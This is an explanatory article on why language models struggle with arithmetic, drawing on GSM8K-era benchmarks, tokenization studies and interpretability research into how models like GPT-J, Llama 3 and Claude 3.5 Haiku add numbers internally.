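# Why language models write fluently but slip on arithmetic, and how GSM8K and MATH measured the gap

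## How a language model produces text, and why a sum is a different task

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a document or a question, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece, and repeats the process with the longer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. By 2020, one of these models could write a short news story that readers could hardly tell from a journalist's, but it got about three in four sums wrong when the numbers had four digits.

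From 2021, researchers measured models' mathematical ability mainly with two sets of questions, GSM8K (grade school word problems) and MATH (school competition problems). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet *AI-rithmetic*, a conference paper that tested leading models of 2025, found that accuracy at adding two whole numbers still fell markedly as the numbers grew longer. Why did simple arithmetic lag so far behind harder mathematics, and where does it still fail?

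### One forward pass

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a group of one to three digits. The grouping of digits affects arithmetic, as the next section explains. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and does all its computation on those lists.

The lists then go through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the first stage, called attention, the model computes, for each token, how much weight to give that token and each one before it, and blends information from them into the token's list. After "What is 48 plus 76?", attention brings information about the 48 and the 76 to the position where the answer must appear. In the second stage, a small network transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every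 token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how the layers behave. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, the OpenAI model that much of the early evidence comes from. It had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and its lists were 12,288 numbers long. Neither the parameters nor the number of layers changes while a model answers, so a forward pass through GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers whether the next token is "the" or the first digit of a difficult product.

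To write more than one token, the program picks one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass on the result, a process called autoregressive generation. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare it to completing a film script with the AI character's reply torn off, by repeatedly feeding the script to a machine that can only guess the next word and adding its guess to the script. Each token, including any wrong digit, becomes input for all the later ones.

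### Training, prompts and tests

The parameters start random. During training, the model receives passages of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. It does this by reducing the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. GPT-3 was trained this way on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. According to *shattered compositionality* (2026), a researcher's note on how these models learn, this main phase of training still works in largely the same way.

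Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. A user can also steer a model without changing its parameters, through the prompt, which is the text the user gives the model. The prompt can contain worked examples, with several questions and their answers followed by a new question whose answer is left blank. Brown and colleagues called this the few-shot setting and set out to show how much a very large model could do with it. When the prompt has an instruction but no examples, the setting is called zero-shot.

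Researchers compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They keep the test set, the questions used for scoring, separate from the training questions, because a model that has already seen a question may only be repeating its answer. Accuracy is the percentage of test questions a model gets right.

### Many good words, one good digit

Next-token training suits prose well. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence that begins "I wrote a". A good model should assign high probability to "letter" and "book" and low probability to "waffle". Several continuations are acceptable, and the original writer happened to choose one.

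If a model completing a sentence spreads its probability evenly over "letter", "book", "poem" and "song", any of them will work. If it spreads its probability evenly over four digits in a sum, only one of which is correct, it will write a wrong answer three times in four. The training penalty for that token is the same in both cases, −ln 0.25 or about 1.39, because the formula doesn't distinguish a choice of wording from a matter of fact.

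The same difficulty appears in language tests that require one particular word, such as LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model has no indication that the next word must end the passage, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. When worked examples in the prompt made the required form clear, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. Examples can also show the model that a sum should be followed by a bare number, but they cannot supply the number.

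Next-token training does teach some arithmetic. Text from the web contains lines such as "17 + 34 = 51", and the best possible prediction after the equals sign is the true answer. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a perfect predictor of text would have to be able to add. But such lines are a small part of what people write, and a model can lower its average penalty a great deal by getting better at predicting everything else.

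There is a further cost, which McCoy and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one output is correct for a sum, so the second factor, how common that output is in general, should not affect the answer. That holds only if the model's estimate of the first factor is exact. If the estimate is imprecise, several answers remain possible and the more common ones have an advantage. Models also do worse on rare tasks, because they have had less text to learn them from. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, models from 2023 and 2024, did reasonably well at (9/5)*x* + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at (7/5)*x* + 31, which is no harder to work out but is rarely written down.

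### Too many sums to remember

A model with billions of parameters might be able to memorize every sum of two three-digit numbers, if its training text contained them all. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs. Memorization can't cover twenty-digit addition, because there are 9 × 10¹⁹ twenty-digit numbers and about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs. Even if every one of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens had been a complete and different twenty-digit sum, its training text would have included fewer than one in 10²⁸ of the possible sums.

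People get round this with a procedure. A child learns the hundred sums of two single digits, plus a rule for carrying, and can then add numbers of any length. A model has to learn an equivalent from examples, which is possible on a small scale. For *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), researchers trained a small network of the same general design on 12,288 examples of addition and, in a separate run, on as many of multiplication. It was almost as accurate on numbers it had never seen as on its training examples, and training took 8 minutes for addition and 46 for multiplication on a single graphics card. That network had nothing else to learn, whereas a general language model has to pick up the procedure in passing, from whatever sums its training text happens to include.

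### The arithmetic tests of 2020

The GPT-3 paper gave the first widely read measurement of how well a general model does arithmetic. Brown and colleagues wrote ten small tests, each with 2,000 random questions in plain English, such as "What is 95 times 45?", and counted only exact answers as correct. GPT-3 had no special training for the task, but in the few-shot setting the prompt included 50 worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its zero-shot figures are from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). The column of possible questions is calculated from the ranges of the numbers.

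| Test | Numbers drawn from | Possible questions | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 0–99 | 10,000 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 0–99 | 10,000 | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 0–999 | 1 million | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 0–999 | 1 million | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 0–9,999 | 100 million | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 0–9,999 | 100 million | 7.5 | 26.8 |
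| 5-digit addition | 0–99,999 | 10 billion | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0–99,999 | 10 billion | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 0–99 | 10,000 | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| Two operations on three single digits, e.g. 6 + (4 × 8) | 0–9 | 9,000 | 9.8 | 21.3 |

The test names slightly overstate the model's ability, because the "three-digit" questions drew on every number from 0 to 999, and about a fifth of them involved at least one shorter number. With 2,000 questions, the sampling error is roughly two points either way. The difference between four-digit addition and subtraction could therefore be chance, but subtraction's 14-point lead at three digits is too large for that.

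Accuracy falls steeply as the numbers get longer. The last two rows show that the number of answers to memorise is not the only factor. Two-digit multiplication has exactly as many possible questions as two-digit addition, yet GPT-3 scored 29.2% on multiplication and 100% on addition. The single-digit test has fewer possible questions still, and the model got nearly four-fifths wrong. The number of steps in the calculation seems to matter too, although products and bracketed expressions are probably also rarer in ordinary text than simple sums.

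Model size also mattered. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only about half the time, and scored below 10% on everything else.

In the same paper, Brown and colleagues showed around 80 people in the United States a mixture of real news articles and articles of about 200 words that GPT-3 had written from a headline. The readers correctly judged whether a person or a model had written an article 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. Brown and colleagues note that factual errors could give GPT-3's articles away, but the articles did not have to be accurate to pass the test.

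Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums. They searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction they found 2. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so memorisation could account for about 1% of its correct answers. It also often failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to calculate the answers rather than recall them.

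This is good evidence against plain copying, but the search would have missed a sum set out in columns or with its two numbers in the other order. The absence of a sum from the training text also doesn't show that the model had learned a rule that works equally well for all numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested other GPT-type models whose training data they could inspect. The models did better on questions whose numbers were common in that data, and in some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) gives a small example of a similar effect. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, a popular pair whose sum is 99999999, but when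 given 12345678 and 8765432, it wrote 99999999 again instead of 21111110.

GPT-3 probably did arithmetic by something between a lookup table and the schoolbook method, using partial procedures that worked best on familiar numbers. It dates from May 2020 and is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so its scores are now useful as a starting point.

### Three ways to answer

GPT-3's ten tests also measured only direct answers. A model that answers 95 × 45 directly writes 4275 with no intermediate steps, so the whole calculation has to fit into the forward passes that produce those few digits. A model can instead write a chain of thought, working out that 95 × 40 is 3800 and 95 × 5 is 475 before adding them, which gives it many more forward passes and lets it use its own partial results. It can also use a tool, writing a line of code for a calculator or Python interpreter to run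 and copying out the result. Accuracy on the same question can differ greatly between the three methods, so an arithmetic score is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the model was free to use.

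## How numbers are represented to the model

A model starts from the tokens in the question, whether it answers directly, writes out steps or calls a calculator. A program called the tokenizer produces these tokens, and where it splits a long number affects the model's arithmetic.

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words get their own tokens, which suits prose, but numbers are split inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for only some three-digit strings, so a number like 710 could be one token while 711 was not. The tokenizer also split different four-digit numbers in different places.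 This inconsistency may have contributed to GPT-3's steep fall in accuracy beyond three digits.

Later tokenizers treat numbers more regularly. Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 1 and 2, and Mistral's models give every digit its own token. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, 1,110 in all, and cuts a long number into groups of three starting from the left. Developers haven't settled on either scheme. Meta switched to multi-digit tokens with Llama 3, while Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 use single digits, as Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) note in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

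### Groups that do not line up

Splitting the numbers in 1234567 + 98765 from the left into tokens of up to three digits gives 123|456|7 and 987|65. The token 123 then stands for 123 × 10⁴, while 987 stands for 987 × 10². To add the numbers, a model has to break up 987, because its 9 lines up with the 3 of 123 and its 87 lines up with the 45 of 456. Grouping digits from the right, as people do when they write large numbers with commas, avoids this problem.

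| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 987 · 65 | 133 · 333 · 2 |
| Threes from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 98 · 765 | 1 · 333 · 332 |
| Single digits | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | 9 · 8 · 7 · 6 · 5 | 1 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 2 |

Singh and Strouse could not change the tokenizer in OpenAI's models, so they changed how the numbers were written. The tokenizer has no token that mixes digits and commas, so writing 8,302,080 instead of 8302080 forces it to group the digits from the right. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers in both forms, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

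Spaces, dollar signs and hash marks worked about as well as commas in the same places. Hardly anyone writes 8#302#080, so commas probably did not help simply because people often write numbers that way. The separators also add tokens, and therefore forward passes, but this extra computation does not seem to explain the gain either. The gain did not appear when Singh and Strouse added separators that kept the left-hand grouping, or when they put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

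On a larger set of 1,300 sums without commas, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as with commas when the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers. When the answer had one more digit, accuracy fell to 8.25%. Almost all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong.

One of Singh and Strouse's sums, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, suggests why splitting numbers into tokens can make addition harder. The model receives the inputs as 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 and has to write the answer as 118|315|36. Adding the leading groups gives 1182, which is too long for one token. The first token of the answer is 118, and the 2, raised to 3 by a carry, becomes the first digit of the next token, followed by digits from other groups.

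GPT-3.5 missed only 56 of the 900 sums whose answers were no longer than the longer input. In two-thirds of those sums, the inputs had different lengths, so their digit groups did not line up, as in 1234567 + 98765. The model must therefore have solved at least 90% of the sums with mismatched inputs. It struggled mainly when the answer's groups lined up with neither input's. The number of carries made no clear difference. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next group should arrive.

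When worked examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the question with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the commas were there from the start. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less. So the model could regroup the digits by writing them out again, but it did not do so within a forward pass.

The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. It stayed as wide in later versions of GPT-3.5, narrowed in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model.

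### One digit at a time

Singh and Strouse expected single-digit tokens to avoid this kind of misalignment, since every token then covers one column. But *AI-rithmetic*, a later Google paper, looked for answers that matched the sum with one number shifted sideways. It found more of them overall from models that give each digit its own token (the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemma 3) than from models with three-digit tokens. Gemini and Gemma usually shifted the number by one place, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens cover up to three digits, usually shifted it by three. In both cases the typical shift is one token wide, which suggests that the models lose track of which tokens line up with each other.

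Longer tokens may even help, because they leave a model fewer tokens to keep in order. A 60-digit number is 20 tokens in groups of three digits and 60 tokens in single digits. But the model then has a bigger table of sums to learn, with a million possible pairs of three-digit groups instead of a hundred pairs of single digits.

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the tokenizer mainly affects what the model has to write. If 578 is one token, the model must predict all three digits in a single forward pass, and training scores the token as a whole, so getting two digits right earns no credit. If 5, 7 and 8 are separate tokens, training scores each digit separately.

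One experiment separated reading from writing by training small four-layer models from scratch on three-digit addition, with the digits reversed so that carries moved in the direction of writing. It tested every combination of splitting the question and the answer into single digits or whole numbers. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably however the question was split, while models that wrote whole numbers did not.

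Among the five best saved versions of each model, those that read and wrote single digits reached a final accuracy of 100%, and those that read whole numbers but wrote digits reached 98.6%. Models that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, against 85.3% for those that both read and wrote whole numbers. These last two groups differ only in how they read numbers, so reading seems to matter as well as writing. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on a full-sized commercial model, where one tokenizer handles both the question and the answer.

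Models split up numbers in different ways, which makes published comparisons harder to interpret. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split up numbers, and 83 compared models that split them differently without noting the difference.

### Knowing which column a digit is in

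A digit's value depends on how many digits follow it, but the model cannot use later tokens when it processes each position. If 98765 is split into the tokens 987 and 65, the model cannot yet tell at 987 whether the token stands for 987, 987 × 10² or something larger. It can determine this only at later positions.

Models do receive a signal about position, usually a count of tokens from the start of the text or the distance between two tokens, but neither is the same as place value. With single-digit tokens in 1234567+98765, each digit of the second number comes six tokens after the digit with the same place value in the first. If the second number had twenty digits, the distance would be 21. A model has to get this distance right for every new sum, and an error of one token would misalign the two numbers by one place.

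McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that working out which column a digit belongs to was harder for a model than the addition. An earlier remedy labelled each digit with a letter, as in a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9, but this doubled the length of the answer. McLeish and colleagues instead encoded the column in an embedding, a learned list of numbers that the model attaches to a token. Their Abacus embeddings attach the same list to every digit in the same column. The researchers wrote the numbers backwards, units first, so that a digit's position from the start of the number gave its place value.

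A model trained on 20-digit numbers would never have used the embeddings for the 50th or 90th digit, so in training the count began at a random point between 1 and 100, the same for both numbers and the answer. At test time it began at 1.

Small models were trained for one day on a single graphics card to add numbers of up to 20 digits, then tested on numbers of up to 100 digits. Models with Abacus embeddings and an otherwise standard design got 92.9% of these longer sums right. Feeding the input into every layer and running the same layers more than once raised that to 99.1%. The models still added well at 120 digits, which is six times the training length. The best earlier method had reached two and a half times its training length.

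This is good evidence that a missing sense of place value accounts for much of the difficulty, and that models of this general type can learn long addition. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the models did only arithmetic, with each number's digits in reverse order. In the usual order, counting digits from the start of a number doesn't give place value, since the 4 comes first in both 40 and 4,000. McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings work alongside the position signals that general models use, but did not test them on ordinary language.

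### Common numbers and likely answers

Even a perfectly aligned number may be rare in the training data. Razeghi and colleagues, whose finding on common numbers is described in the previous section, counted how often each number appeared in their models' training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They then tested the models on multiplication and addition.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had accuracy more than 20 percentage points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% of products right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training text than when it was among the rarest tenth. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. With eight examples in the prompt, there was no gap in converting decades to years, which only requires adding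 a zero to the end. All the numbers were below 100, and even the rare ones appeared in the training text on the order of millions of times.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the differences. Some common numbers, such as 10, 20 and 50, are also easy to multiply by, which would produce some of the same pattern. Singh and Strouse looked for a frequency effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found no strong one. They had no access to the training data, so they estimated frequency roughly from the order in which the tokenizer had formed its tokens.

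McCoy and colleagues tested their prediction that a model leans towards common answers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, but when there were 29 it again answered 30, which people write more often. The same bias appeared outside arithmetic. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding method was the same.

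They also checked whether uncommon answers alone could explain the poor results on (7/5)*x* + 31, an unfamiliar formula similar to the Celsius conversion. When they chose inputs that gave both formulas the same correct answers, GPT-4 still scored 44% on the conversion and 0% on the other formula, which suggests that the rarity of the task itself lowered the score. GPT-4 also sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but only 32% of the time in reverse order. With numbers, where people ask for ascending and descending order about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%.

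These experiments used models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy on ordinary sums has risen a lot since. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models on adding two whole numbers of up to about 20 digits, and most scored between 73.8% and 99.8%. When they replaced the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols, accuracy fell to about 7.5% or less, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropping from 99.81% to 7.51%. Some models also got A + B right but B + A wrong for up to a fifth of the pairs.

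Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying a rule. The symbol test is harsh, because a model has to keep track of ten new symbols while it adds, which would slow a person down too. Still, it shows that what the models had learned was tied closely to the ordinary digits. The failures with reversed order are stronger evidence of pattern matching, because those sums used familiar digits and a carrying procedure should give the same answer either way.

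### 9.11 and 9.9

Perhaps the best-known error of this kind is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey, attributes this error to tokenization. Tokenizers often split these numbers into 9|.|11 and 9|.|9, so a model that compares the last tokens, 11 and 9, gets the order wrong. If each digit were its own token, the model would compare 1 with 9 first and get the order right.

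The explanation is plausible, but Ni does not test it directly. Models may instead be following the order used in software versions and numbered headings, which are common in training text and where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Ni's results do not settle the question. Claude Opus 4.6 compared decimals accurately at much greater lengths than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. If Gemini 3 still gives each digit its own token, as Gemini 2.5 did, single-digit tokens were not enough to put it ahead.

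Ni also tested the three models on basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. All three were better at reading numbers (comparing them, converting between formats, counting digits) than at calculating with them. Accuracy across all tasks fell sharply with longer numbers, from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 dropped from 92.5% to 63.4% with minimal reasoning, but with a long chain of thought it stayed near 85% at both lengths, using about 21 times as many tokens. Newer versions of all three models have since been released.

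Remedies such as changing the tokenizer or adding Abacus embeddings generally require training a model again from the start, as Ni points out. For an existing model, that leaves fine-tuning, written steps and outside tools.

The form of the input can explain only some of the errors. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplications as typed numerals, as pictures and as speech. In matching checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form. Their error rate on the products still rose as the numbers grew, so most of the errors arose in the calculation.

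## What happens inside the model when it adds two small numbers

Anyone who has a model's parameters could in principle trace a calculation from start to finish by recording every intermediate number in a forward pass, but there are too many numbers to read. GPT-J, for instance, holds 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 28 layers. Researchers have therefore concentrated on small sums. Meta's Llama 3 models have a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and its answer, 158, is one. Because the answer is a single token, the model has to do the whole calculation in one forward pass, and the way digits are grouped into tokens doesn't affect it.

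### Many rough rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, first looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that do arithmetic. They used activation patching, which copies a value from one run of the model into another. They recorded each component's output on a sum such as 21 + 17, then ran the model on 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with the recorded one. If the probability of 158 fell, or that of 38 rose, the component affected the answer.

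Only a few of the attention components had much effect on the answer. They copied information about the two numbers and the operation to the last position, at the equals sign. At that position, the small networks in the middle and late layers had much more effect than the attention components.

To find out when the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact, here the answer, from the model's recorded lists without changing the model. The probes could predict the answer reliably only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

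Each small network contains thousands of neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming list, and the more strongly it responds, the more of its own fixed list it adds to the output. This makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Nikankin and colleagues tested how many neurons the model needs by ablation, which means disabling parts of a model to see how its performance changes. When they left about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) intact and replaced the other neurons' responses with averages over many sums, the model kept most of its performance.

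They then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, when the result has a certain last digit, or when the two numbers are equal. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

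Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule that favours results below 165 would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works for some cases.

The researchers tested this by disabling all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that the disabled neurons' rule covered, and by less on other sums. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from different points in training, disabling the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a given sum cut accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. The rules built up gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced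 an earlier method.

The account explains the model's successes better than its mistakes. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, though Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the sums it got wrong, which only weakly explains why the model failed.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by examining how a model stores a number. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right, respectively.

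They gave GPT-J each number from 0 to 360 and took its lists after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into repeating waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave with a period of 100, because people write numbers in base 10, and a straight-line component that grows with the number. They proposed that the model stores a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities:

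*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 fall on the same point, so the position gives the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, or helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole code a helix.

Numbers stored this way can be added by rotation, much as adding nine hours to six o'clock gives three o'clock. The positions for 36 + 59, in fractions of a full turn, are as follows.

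| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning of the sum's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | last two digits are 95 |

In principle, the circle in the last row, with period 100, is enough to determine the last two digits. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is much less likely to be misread. The straight-line component can distinguish 95 from 195.

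To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's list with the one their formula produces for the right number. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's internal score for the right answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they used the real list. A polynomial formula with as many terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the lists did about as much damage as removing the lists entirely.

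GPT-J seems to compute the sum in stages. A few attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes of the two numbers to the last position. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer token.

The evidence is thinnest for the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the codes for the two numbers go in and the code for the sum come out. The identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* would combine the two codes, but they could not find where the model computes it. The helix also explained less of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. It did worse than a generic summary of the same size on integer division, on multiplying by 1.5 and on solving a simple equation.

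### A circle for each digit

The mistakes models make in addition also suggest that they store numbers as separate digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. When they varied the count from four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. If the model stored each number as a single quantity, like a length, noise should instead produce answers that are slightly too large or too small.

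Levy and Geva trained probes to find each digit's position on its own ten-step circle. The probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token. A probe trained to place the whole number on one large circle was correct less than 1% of the time. Probes for most other number bases were correct no more than about 20% of the time.

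Levy and Geva's account matches Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 10 for the last digit, but the two accounts differ on the tens. On Levy and Geva's tens circle, 30 and 39 share a point and 40 is at the next one, while on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 100, 39 is right beside 40.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also edited the model's internal representation of numbers. They gave the model questions of the form "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's position on its circle by half a turn. This should add 5 to that digit without carrying, so rotating the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A similar edit that treated the number as a single quantity worked less than 1% of the time. So the digit circles affect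 the answer, but because at least 85% of the edits missed their exact target, the model probably stores the number in other ways too.

### 36 + 59 by two paths

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers, at Anthropic, trained a substitute for the model's small networks. The substitute has 30 million units, called features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers could then trace which active features drove which others, from the question to the answer.

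For 36 + 59, the trace shows two paths running side by side.

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which in turn leads to one for a sum ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. No step in the trace carries a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the estimate already accounts for the full size of both numbers.

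When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate adjustment of its parameters. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates within a forward pass.

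The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model had apparently learned a piece of addition that it could use wherever a sum was needed, rather than only memorising lines such as "36 + 59 = 95".

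Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the substitute copies the original model imperfectly. The trace for 36 + 59 is good evidence that the model can add this way, but it doesn't show that the model adds every pair this way.

### An algorithm or a collection of heuristics

None of these accounts explains addition as simple recall of stored sums. Levy and Geva point out that Llama 3 8B gets about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, even though there are around 10¹⁴ such sums. Researchers disagree about what the model does instead. Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules that each work for only some sums, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one procedure, the Clock algorithm, that applies to all of them.

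The two descriptions overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be detecting a position on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be detecting the straight-line component. Claude's two paths look like a coarse and a fine version of the same scheme.

The interventions don't settle the matter either. Disabling one type of neuron mainly hurt the sums that its rule covered, which favours separate rules, since breaking one step of a shared procedure should hurt every sum. But a clock built from neurons that each cover part of a circle would show the same selective damage. Kantamneni and Tegmark's swaps show that a single formula captures most of the information the model needs about a number, but not how the model combines two numbers, and that step could be a collection of rough rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept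 that the Clock may be one of several methods in use, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

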